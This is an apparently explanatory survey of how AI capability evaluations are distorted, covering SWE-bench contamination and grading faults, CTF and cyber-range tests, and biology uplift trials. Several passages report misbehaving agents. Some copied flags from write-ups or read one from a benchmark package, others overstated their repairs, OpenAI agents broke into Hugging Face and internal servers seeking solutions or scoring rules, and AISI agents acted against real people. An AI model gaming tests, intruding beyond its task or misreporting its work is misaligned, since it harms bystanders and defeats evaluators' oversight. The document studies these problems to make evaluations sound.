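On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty grading. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, or checked for features it didn't request. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. The faulty tasks they found number about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

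The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task did not specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the software version that introduced that setting. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the tasks. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many, so the results show that the models had been exposed to some tasks but not how much this inflated their scores.

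A later score suggests that the amount was large. Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97 percent by September 1, 2026. If it attempted all 500 tasks, it failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. A system could guess some unstated details from a project's conventions, but it more likely passed so many faulty tasks by recalling solutions. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

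OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Leading models started at 23.3 percent on its 731 public tasks, at roughly the time when the best scores on Verified were between 75 and 81 percent. That gap does not measure how much of the Verified score came from memorization, because the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are longer and more complex, and models would have scored lower on them even without any contamination. Within eight months, the top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3 percent.

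OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro. Automated screening flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, and software engineers working separately judged 249 broken. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and retracts its earlier recommendation. The retraction came on July 8, less than five months after the recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

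Three separate problems can thus distort the same score, and each needs its own check.

| Problem | Effect on the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises it | Compare with new tasks of equal difficulty |
| A harder set of tasks | Lowers it, as it should | Give the same tasks to people or other models |
| Faulty grading | Lowers it if the tests are too strict, raises it if they are too lax | Grade solutions already known to be right or wrong |

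Vrdoljak and colleagues built the third check into their benchmark. Each task's grader had to give full marks to the author's solution and none to the unchanged code. For 35 tasks it also had to accept a different correct solution, and for 30 it had to reject a deliberate cheat, such as a change to the tests themselves.

On SWE-bench Pro, the problems are hard to separate even with OpenAI's figures. The top model scored 80.3 percent, which means it solved 587 tasks. The engineers left only 482 tasks unchallenged, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault was a test so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, mostly tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. The model may have recalled those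 solutions, copied them or happened to match what the tests required. OpenAI's July audit reports no new check for contamination, so it can't show which of these happened.

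## Cyber evaluations on unpublished challenges and vulnerabilities

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking puzzle. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and players must exploit the vulnerability to read it. Common categories include cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so the puzzles are easy to grade, and evaluators use them to test AI agents as well as people.

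After a contest, players publish write-ups that explain how they solved each challenge, often with the flag included. If an agent has seen a write-up, in training or during the test, a correct flag no longer shows that it could have broken in by itself. Copying a flag, which is one line of text, is also easier than copying a solution on SWE-bench, where a model at least has to produce working code.

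### Old challenges and live contests

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared how the same AI agents performed on old and new challenges. The old challenges were 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from contests between 2017 and 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used collections of this kind to assess new models. The new challenges were 176 puzzles from five contests in July and August 2025. The agents attempted these while the contests were running, before anyone had published a solution.

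Entering several agents in a live contest could distort the public scoreboard, so Lee and colleagues entered them all under one team account. Their software sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge and kept each agent's progress separate, so no agent could see what another had solved.

The three models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. Each ran in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three tries per challenge and about $3 of model use per try. The table shows the percentage of challenges solved.

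| Model | Harness | Old challenges | Live contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| All six combinations | | 14.4 | 6.3 |

Every combination's solve rate was at least twice as high on the old challenges as on the new ones. Lee and colleagues note that the order of the three models stayed the same, but the live scores are based on very few solves. For example, Gemini led Claude by 22 solves to 18 in the live contests.

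### Contamination or harder puzzles?

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, contamination and difficulty, and acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate them. As a rough measure of difficulty, they use the weights that the website CTFtime gives to contests, based on participation, results and a community vote. The live contests were harder on this measure, with an average weight of 39.64 compared with 31.64 for the old ones, though Lee and colleagues call the two sets broadly comparable.

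Two contests account for the difference. UIUCTF had a weight of 69.35 and SekaiCTF 55, while the other three were each just under 25, below the average for the old challenges. At SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations failed to earn a rank, apparently because they solved nothing. Comparing the old challenges with only the three lighter contests would have been a fairer test of contamination, though a contest's weight is a poor guide to the difficulty of any single puzzle in it. The share of human teams that solved each puzzle would be a better measure of how much harder the new puzzles were, much as a target-trained reference measures the difficulty of a password list.

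A second experiment tried to measure contamination directly. Lee and colleagues reran D-CIPHER on the old challenges with an added instruction not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6 to 9.7 percent). D-CIPHER with these two models had solved 5.4 percent of the live challenges, so the instruction removed about half of the gap between old and live challenges.

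That result is weak evidence for contamination. A prompt can't make a model forget a solution. The instruction also seems to rule out general knowledge of computer security, which the agents needed for any challenge. Lee and colleagues did not try the instruction in the live contests, where a similar drop would have shown that it simply made the agents worse. The drop is also small enough to be partly luck. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, chance would produce a difference of 14 solves or more about one time in ten.

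The study therefore leaves the cause of the gap open. But whether the old puzzles were familiar or just easier, anyone who had used the old benchmark to predict how these agents would do in the five contests would have overestimated them by more than a factor of two.

### Agents that looked up the answer

Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old challenges. Across three models and 180 challenges, it achieved 130 solves (24.07 percent) with the tool and 68 (12.59 percent) without it. The logs contain 71 cases in which an agent used a published solution. In 63 it copied the flag, and in the other 8 it followed a write-up. One agent installed a software package belonging to the benchmark and read the flag from it.

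The 71 cases outnumber the 62 extra solves, so copying could account for the entire gain. It may account for somewhat less, because some cases may involve the same challenge and the agents might have solved a few challenges without copying.

The agents' instructions required them to begin with a web search, and an example plan in one of the prompts suggested looking for "techniques and solutions". The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would copy without being told to search.

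Turning off the internet would prevent the copying, but it would make the test less realistic, since human players and real attackers look things up all the time. A live contest avoids this trade-off because there is nothing to copy yet. But each contest can serve as an unseen target only once. Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error, and players usually publish their solutions soon after a contest ends.

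### Flaws that nobody has published

People design CTF challenges to be solvable. A real vulnerability is a mistake, and finding a way to exploit it may be much harder or much easier than solving a puzzle. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested agents on vulnerabilities that had no public solution. Four of their five test environments contained flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a protocol variant they built for the study. They had reported the real flaws privately, and some still had no public advisory or fix at the time of the tests.

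The researchers withhold the names of the software because naming it could help someone exploit the flaws. Outsiders therefore can't easily check that the flaws were unpublished, and have to rely on the researchers' word. Heldt and colleagues also accept that the absence of a public solution doesn't prove that a model never saw one in training. Still, they know much more about what was public than someone who downloads a benchmark does.

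In the attack tasks, an agent had to produce a working exploit. In the repair tasks, it had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. Each task had a three-hour limit. Grading programs scored each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The table shows the average scores of the seven systems.

| Model | Harness | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0.600 | 0.217 |
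| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI's cyber-access programme) | Codex | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenCode | 0.044 | 0.217 |

Each average covers at most five environments under two sets of instructions, so the small differences among the top four attack scores mean little. The large differences may reflect more than the models. Both systems that ran in the Codex harness got the same low attack score, and Heldt and colleagues caution that performance depends on the model, harness and budget together. They chose software they knew well and agents that had done well on earlier security benchmarks, so neither the flaws nor the systems are a random sample.

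The same study includes 209 vulnerabilities that were already public. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of them (96 percent), Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 (80 percent) and GPT-5.3-Codex attacked 161 (77 percent). It is tempting to set these rates against the best score of 0.600 on the unpublished flaws and treat the difference as the effect of publication. That would be a mistake, for several reasons:

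- No model in the first group appears in the second.
- The public flaws all concerned memory safety, meaning errors in how a program uses the computer's memory, while the unpublished ones came from the researchers' various areas of expertise.
- An attack on a public flaw either passed or failed, so 96 percent is a success rate. A score of 0.600 includes partial credit and could come from many different mixtures of full and partial successes.
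- For the public flaws, the agents received diagnostic information about the crash that each flaw caused.

Heldt and colleagues state that the difference between the two collections cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of difficulty, choice of system and scoring. The first PassGAN paper's match rates for RockYou and LinkedIn have the same problem, because the paper counted passwords differently for each. A cleaner design would test the same systems on public and unpublished flaws of similar type and difficulty, and grade the results the same way.

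Grading was difficult even with full knowledge of the flaws. In a further experiment, the researchers looked at 524 intervals during repair work when the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them, at least one other exploit still did. A repair can therefore pass a hidden test but leave the software vulnerable, much as an incomplete fix could pass the lax tests in SWE-bench Pro.

### Telling a solution from a shortcut

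A correct flag is evidence that an agent reached the right answer, but evaluators need the log of its actions to see how it got there. Agents' own summaries are a poor substitute for the log. In a sample of runs that Heldt and colleagues reviewed, agents claimed 12 times to have completely repaired an unpublished flaw, but 9 of those repairs did not earn full credit.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, analysed the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. They arranged each log as a sequence of actions and results, then located the first action that attacked the target and the first place where the flag appeared. If the target revealed the flag after an attack, they counted the solve as real. If the flag appeared without an attack, the challenge had left it exposed.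 If it came from an outside website, the agent had looked it up. When it appeared only in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

The agents obtained 1,056 correct flags. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and case numbers.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
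| Worked out by reasoning, without a visible attack | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag left exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2 percent that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Most of these flags came from badly built challenges, and only 17 showed direct signs of memory or outside help. In one of those cases, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag. In another, the agent could not reach its target and found the write-up in the contest organisers' public files.

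The figure of 17 almost certainly understates the influence of published solutions. If a model remembers a write-up and follows its steps against the target, the log looks like a real solution. Log analysis can show that an attack took place, but not whether the model worked out the method or recalled it. Only testing on an unseen target addresses that question, so the two checks complement each other.

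AI models did most of the labelling, which introduces some error. Security researchers who judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the labels agreed with them on 93.5 percent of the real solves and 86.7 percent of the cases without a visible attack. A simple keyword search would have been much less accurate, since it flagged nearly equal shares of the solves backed by an attack (28 percent) and the unsupported ones (29 percent). The same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and reveal a carelessly exposed flag in another.

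Counting only flags that followed a visible attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points (the paper prints these as percentages, but its counts fit only percentage points). This standard is too strict in that it also rejects the 115 flags that models legitimately worked out. Applying it changed the models' ranking considerably on some benchmarks and little on others. Cybench, a widely used collection of professional-level challenges, had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31 percent. The agents solved fewer of its challenges than of any other benchmark's, so even a hard benchmark can give credit for shortcuts.

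Evaluators need to check each run rather than just delete the faulty challenges, because the same challenge can test one agent well and another badly. At least one model obtained the flag in 196 of the 240 challenges, and in 40 percent of those 196, some correct flags followed a real attack and others didn't.

### Keeping the test secret while it runs

An unpublished test can still leak to the agent taking it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into OpenAI's own research systems. According to Heldt and colleagues, the agents were looking for benchmark solutions. The nonprofit evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored,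 rather than to steal the answers.

Both accounts describe agents looking for information that the evaluators had not given them. Even without the answers, an agent with access to the scoring rules may be able to pass without doing the task. Evaluators must therefore keep both the held-out set and its scoring rules out of the system's training data and inaccessible to it during the test. Password researchers do not have this problem with a model like PassGAN, which can only output guesses and so cannot open the file that contains the answers.

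The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests. Restricting internet access makes a test safer and harder to cheat on, but less like a real attack.

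### From puzzles to networks

A CTF challenge usually tests one skill, whereas an attack on a company involves many steps across several machines. AISI uses cyber ranges to measure these longer attacks. It describes the ranges as simulated networks built by experts, with vulnerabilities arranged in a chain. The attack starts just after the intruder gains access to the network. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* adds that a range should closely represent the systems evaluators care about and should measure effects beyond finding a hidden piece of text.

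AISI reported on three ranges in 2026.

| Range | Reported | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
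| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, shows how much the choice of test matters. The model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level CTF challenges but finished this range in only 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps per attempt. It was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a larger budget would probably have improved the result.

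AISI concluded from the April result only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off a security alert, so AISI could not say whether it could attack a well-defended system. The designers had also placed the weaknesses deliberately, so a route to the goal was certain to exist, which isn't true of every real network.

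By May, AISI's shorter tasks were becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the set's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer estimate the task length at which they begin to fail. AISI again noted that these results did not show how well the models would do against defended systems.

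### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to answer part of that question. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

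Zero Energy is an unusually good unseen target because its designers planted no route, so there was no intended solution for a model to memorize. A CTF challenge has an author's solution from the start, which may leak. The models could still draw on general knowledge about the software in the network, but a real attacker would do that too.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help. It also considered the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold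 in OpenAI's safety framework.

The test left out some of the obstacles an attacker would normally face. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring capability but doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Repeated runs can't average out this error, because it helps the model in every run it affects. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which suggests that the range was not trivially easy, but the comparison is fair only if that older model had the same head start.

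If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs mean that the true success rate on this network is very likely above 78 percent (the lower 95 percent confidence limit). But all twelve runs had the same target, so they don't measure how much the success rate varies between hardened networks. A password researcher who tested a model many times on LinkedIn passwords and never on another site's would have the same problem.

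As of the end of 2026, the two strongest models AISI has tested on its hardest range both solved it in every completed run, so they can no longer be ranked by success rate, though they still differ in time and cost. AISI expects to test models from other companies, and in April it announced that it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the National Cyber Security Centre is already urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

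## Uplift studies: from test questions to laboratory work

The AI agents in AISI's cyber ranges attacked simulated networks without human help. A chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself, so the danger it poses in biology depends partly on the person using it. Evaluators therefore measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift on a task about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4.

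Earlier trials often had only eight to ten participants. Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI answered far more biology questions correctly than novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how many novices completed a laboratory workflow. This looks like what would happen if a model did well on familiar test questions and badly on an unseen target, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

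### How an uplift study works

The basic measure is a subtraction:

uplift = mean performance with AI − mean performance with the control resources

Performance can be a test score or the share of people who finish a task. The control group usually has the internet without AI tools, because someone planning harm would have a search engine anyway. If the control group had no resources, the measured uplift would include everything a search could have found.

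Most studies assign people to the two groups at random. If participants could choose, the more technically confident ones might pick the AI, and their skill would look like uplift. A study can also test each person both with and without AI, on different questions. This helps when a study has few participants, because each person's results with AI are compared with their own results without it. The two sets of questions need to be equally hard, though.

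Blinding means keeping people unaware of who is in which group. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect their confidence or effort, but researchers can blind the staff who judge the results. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered the standard for success on one task after their trial had ended but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have picked a standard to favour either group.

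Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. It rises with the number of participants and is low when almost nobody succeeds. If four people succeed in one group and five in the other, one or two lucky participants can erase or reverse the difference.

### What the control group can look up

The internet-only group shows how well people can do with public information alone. It serves roughly the same purpose as the Identity guesser in password research, which only repeated passwords from its training list.

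Memorization therefore affects uplift less directly than it affects a benchmark score. Suppose a model has memorized the answer to a question. If that answer is on the first page of search results, the control group will find it too, and the uplift will be close to zero. If it is in an obscure paper, few controls will find it in time, and the uplift will be large. If nobody has published the answer, the model can't recall it, and any uplift must come from its reasoning or general knowledge of the field.

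The uplift in the second case is still real, because a person planning harm might need that obscure fact. Recall is misleading mainly when the model has memorized something specific to the test, such as its answer key, because a real project has no answer key. A study meant to measure more than access to published facts has to control what both groups can find.

### Novices with AI on written questions

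Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested two groups of novices using eight sets of tasks. The first group had ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. They answered 206 questions from six of the sets, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. The second group had 47 people with a background in science or engineering and some programming experience. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this group to one condition, usually for a single longer task.

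Participants had up to 90 minutes per question in four of the sets, and between 4 and 13 hours per task in the others. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The table shows average percentage scores on four of the tasks or task sets.

| Task or task set | Internet only | With AI | Uplift (points) |
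|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 30.9 |
| One coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | −4.8 |

In the paper, novices' accuracy rose with AI from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, a factor of 3.4. The paper's headline result, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", is actually a ratio of odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the headline claim in slightly different words. The effect is large by either measure, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

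Although the study used many questions, ten people produced all the answers in six of the eight sets, so those results depend heavily on who they were. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, and may have got more out of the AI than most novices would.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the virology test, the experts averaged 22.2 percent, 5.5 points less than the novices with AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Time alone does not explain the AI-assisted novices' higher score, because the novices without AI had the same limit and scored only 5 percent. But the experts might well have matched or passed the AI-assisted novices with as much time.

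On most sets, the models did better without the novices. The best model scored 49.2 percent by itself on a molecular biology test, while novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. The novices failed to bring out the model's full ability, a little like weak harnesses in tests of AI agents. One reason may be that novices can't always tell a good answer from a bad one. When participants with AI said they were 100 percent confident, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

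### Did the models remember the answers?

A few participants in the written study found questions from two of the sets, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where participants could find only a few questions online, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. A model that had learned those answers in training would still have used them, and the study would have counted the benefit as uplift.

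This probably had little effect on the main result. Zhang and colleagues mention publicly released answers only for these two sets, and the uplift on other sets was large. The models may still have recalled facts from the scientific literature that the control group did not find in time. The overall score doesn't separate uplift due to such recall from uplift due to reasoning.

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI made no significant difference. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that the task was based on. They suggest that this changed the task from finding information to interpreting it, which removed much of the AI's advantage. If they are right, a good part of the uplift on similar tasks may come from finding the right source.

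The evidence for this is thin, however. It comes from a single long task with about 15 reported participants, all from the group with programming experience. The instructions accidentally left out a required part of the question, and some models refused to help. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the task without the paper, so they have no direct measure of its effect.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

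Hong and colleagues, most of them from the research nonprofit Active Site, tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biology-related fields. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with their safety classifiers switched off. The control group could use search engines, videos and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post on them. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. Staff assessed the results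 without knowing which group each sample came from.

The study had five tasks. Three formed the core workflow, which used a low-risk virus to model the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
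| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78 | 82 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12 | 18 |
| Measuring genetic material | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core workflow. A one-sided test of whether the AI group did better gave a P value of 0.759, meaning that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76 percent of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI increased the completion rate.

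That does not show that AI had no effect. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the workflow. Subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed in a companion study, predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

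The trial is evidence against the forecasters' predicted gain of 15 percentage points. A rough 95 percent interval for the actual difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, and the trial doesn't rule out a ratio that large. The two comparisons give different results because fewer people in the control group succeeded than the forecasters expected.

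### Signs of help along the way

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group led by 13.5 points (P = 0.059) and succeeded about six days earlier. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead was 17 points and statistically significant (P = 0.025). That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it excludes dropouts, who may have differed between the two groups.

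Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few capable people in one group could give it the lead on many steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress further.

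The researchers then combined all five tasks in one model to use more of the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated ratio for the core workflow is 1.32, even though fewer people completed it with AI than without, because the AI group's better results on the separate tasks raise the estimate.

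The combined estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had reported results two months earlier. Its participants were ten employees of the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory biology. Five used the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024, and five used only the internet. The task was a common procedure that takes about three days, and everyone could try it twice.

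Three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the task on the first attempt. After both attempts, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without it. A laboratory test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had made the intended product.

With groups this small, chance could easily explain the difference. If ChatGPT had no effect, a lead of at least three to one on the first attempt would still occur about a quarter of the time, and a lead of at least three to two in confirmed products would occur half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden some of the benefit of AI.

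Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on statistical significance at all. They think people vary too much and that researchers learn more by watching how participants use AI and where they go wrong. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk told volunteers to press red buttons that did not exist on their equipment. Observations like this can explain why AI fails to help, but they can't show whether it raises the overall success rate, which a company also needs to know when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

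The pilot also shows how hard it is to choose a suitable task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to make a difference. Their own task was too easy. The core workflow in the larger trial was hard enough, but almost nobody with AI completed it either. The most informative task is one that people can do only with help, and researchers don't know in advance which task that will be.

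### Why the studies reached different results

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices in two groups | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 employees new to laboratory biology |
| Models | Several, mostly from 2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 | ChatGPT o1 |
| Tasks | Written questions, design and coding | Five laboratory tasks | One laboratory procedure |
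| Time | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours | About three days per attempt |
| Outcome | Correct answers | All three core tasks completed | Product confirmed by a laboratory test |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% | 2 of 5 |
| With AI | About 17% | 5.2% | 3 of 5 |

Differences between models are unlikely to explain the contrast between the two larger studies, because both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The contrast fits the idea that AI helps more with written questions than with physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

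Part of the contrast comes from how the studies measured success. One scored single questions, while the other required three successes from the same person. If AI raised the success rate on each of three independent tasks from 40 to 50 percent, the share of people who completed all three would nearly double, from 6.4 to 12.5 percent. A trial of this size would probably not detect that increase.

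How the laboratory and written results compare also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or odds. In the best laboratory result, growing cells, AI raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average gain of about 12 points in the written study. But more than half of the control group could already grow cells, so the odds of success rose only 1.8 times, compared with 4.16 times in the written study.

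Even if the gap is real, it does not show that the models had merely memorized the answers to written tests. The laboratory tasks used established techniques, described in textbooks, papers and videos. A model that had memorized these sources but could not reason might still have given useful advice. Low uplift in the laboratory and high uplift on written questions are therefore both weak evidence about whether the models relied on memory.

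To isolate the effect of memorization, researchers could give similar people the same model and the same kind of problem, varying only whether the answers had been published. Comparing a written test with a laboratory trial changes the people, the time, the tasks and the measure of success all at once. The PassGAN evaluation had a simpler form of this problem, because it included no model trained on LinkedIn.

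### Missing skill or wrong advice?

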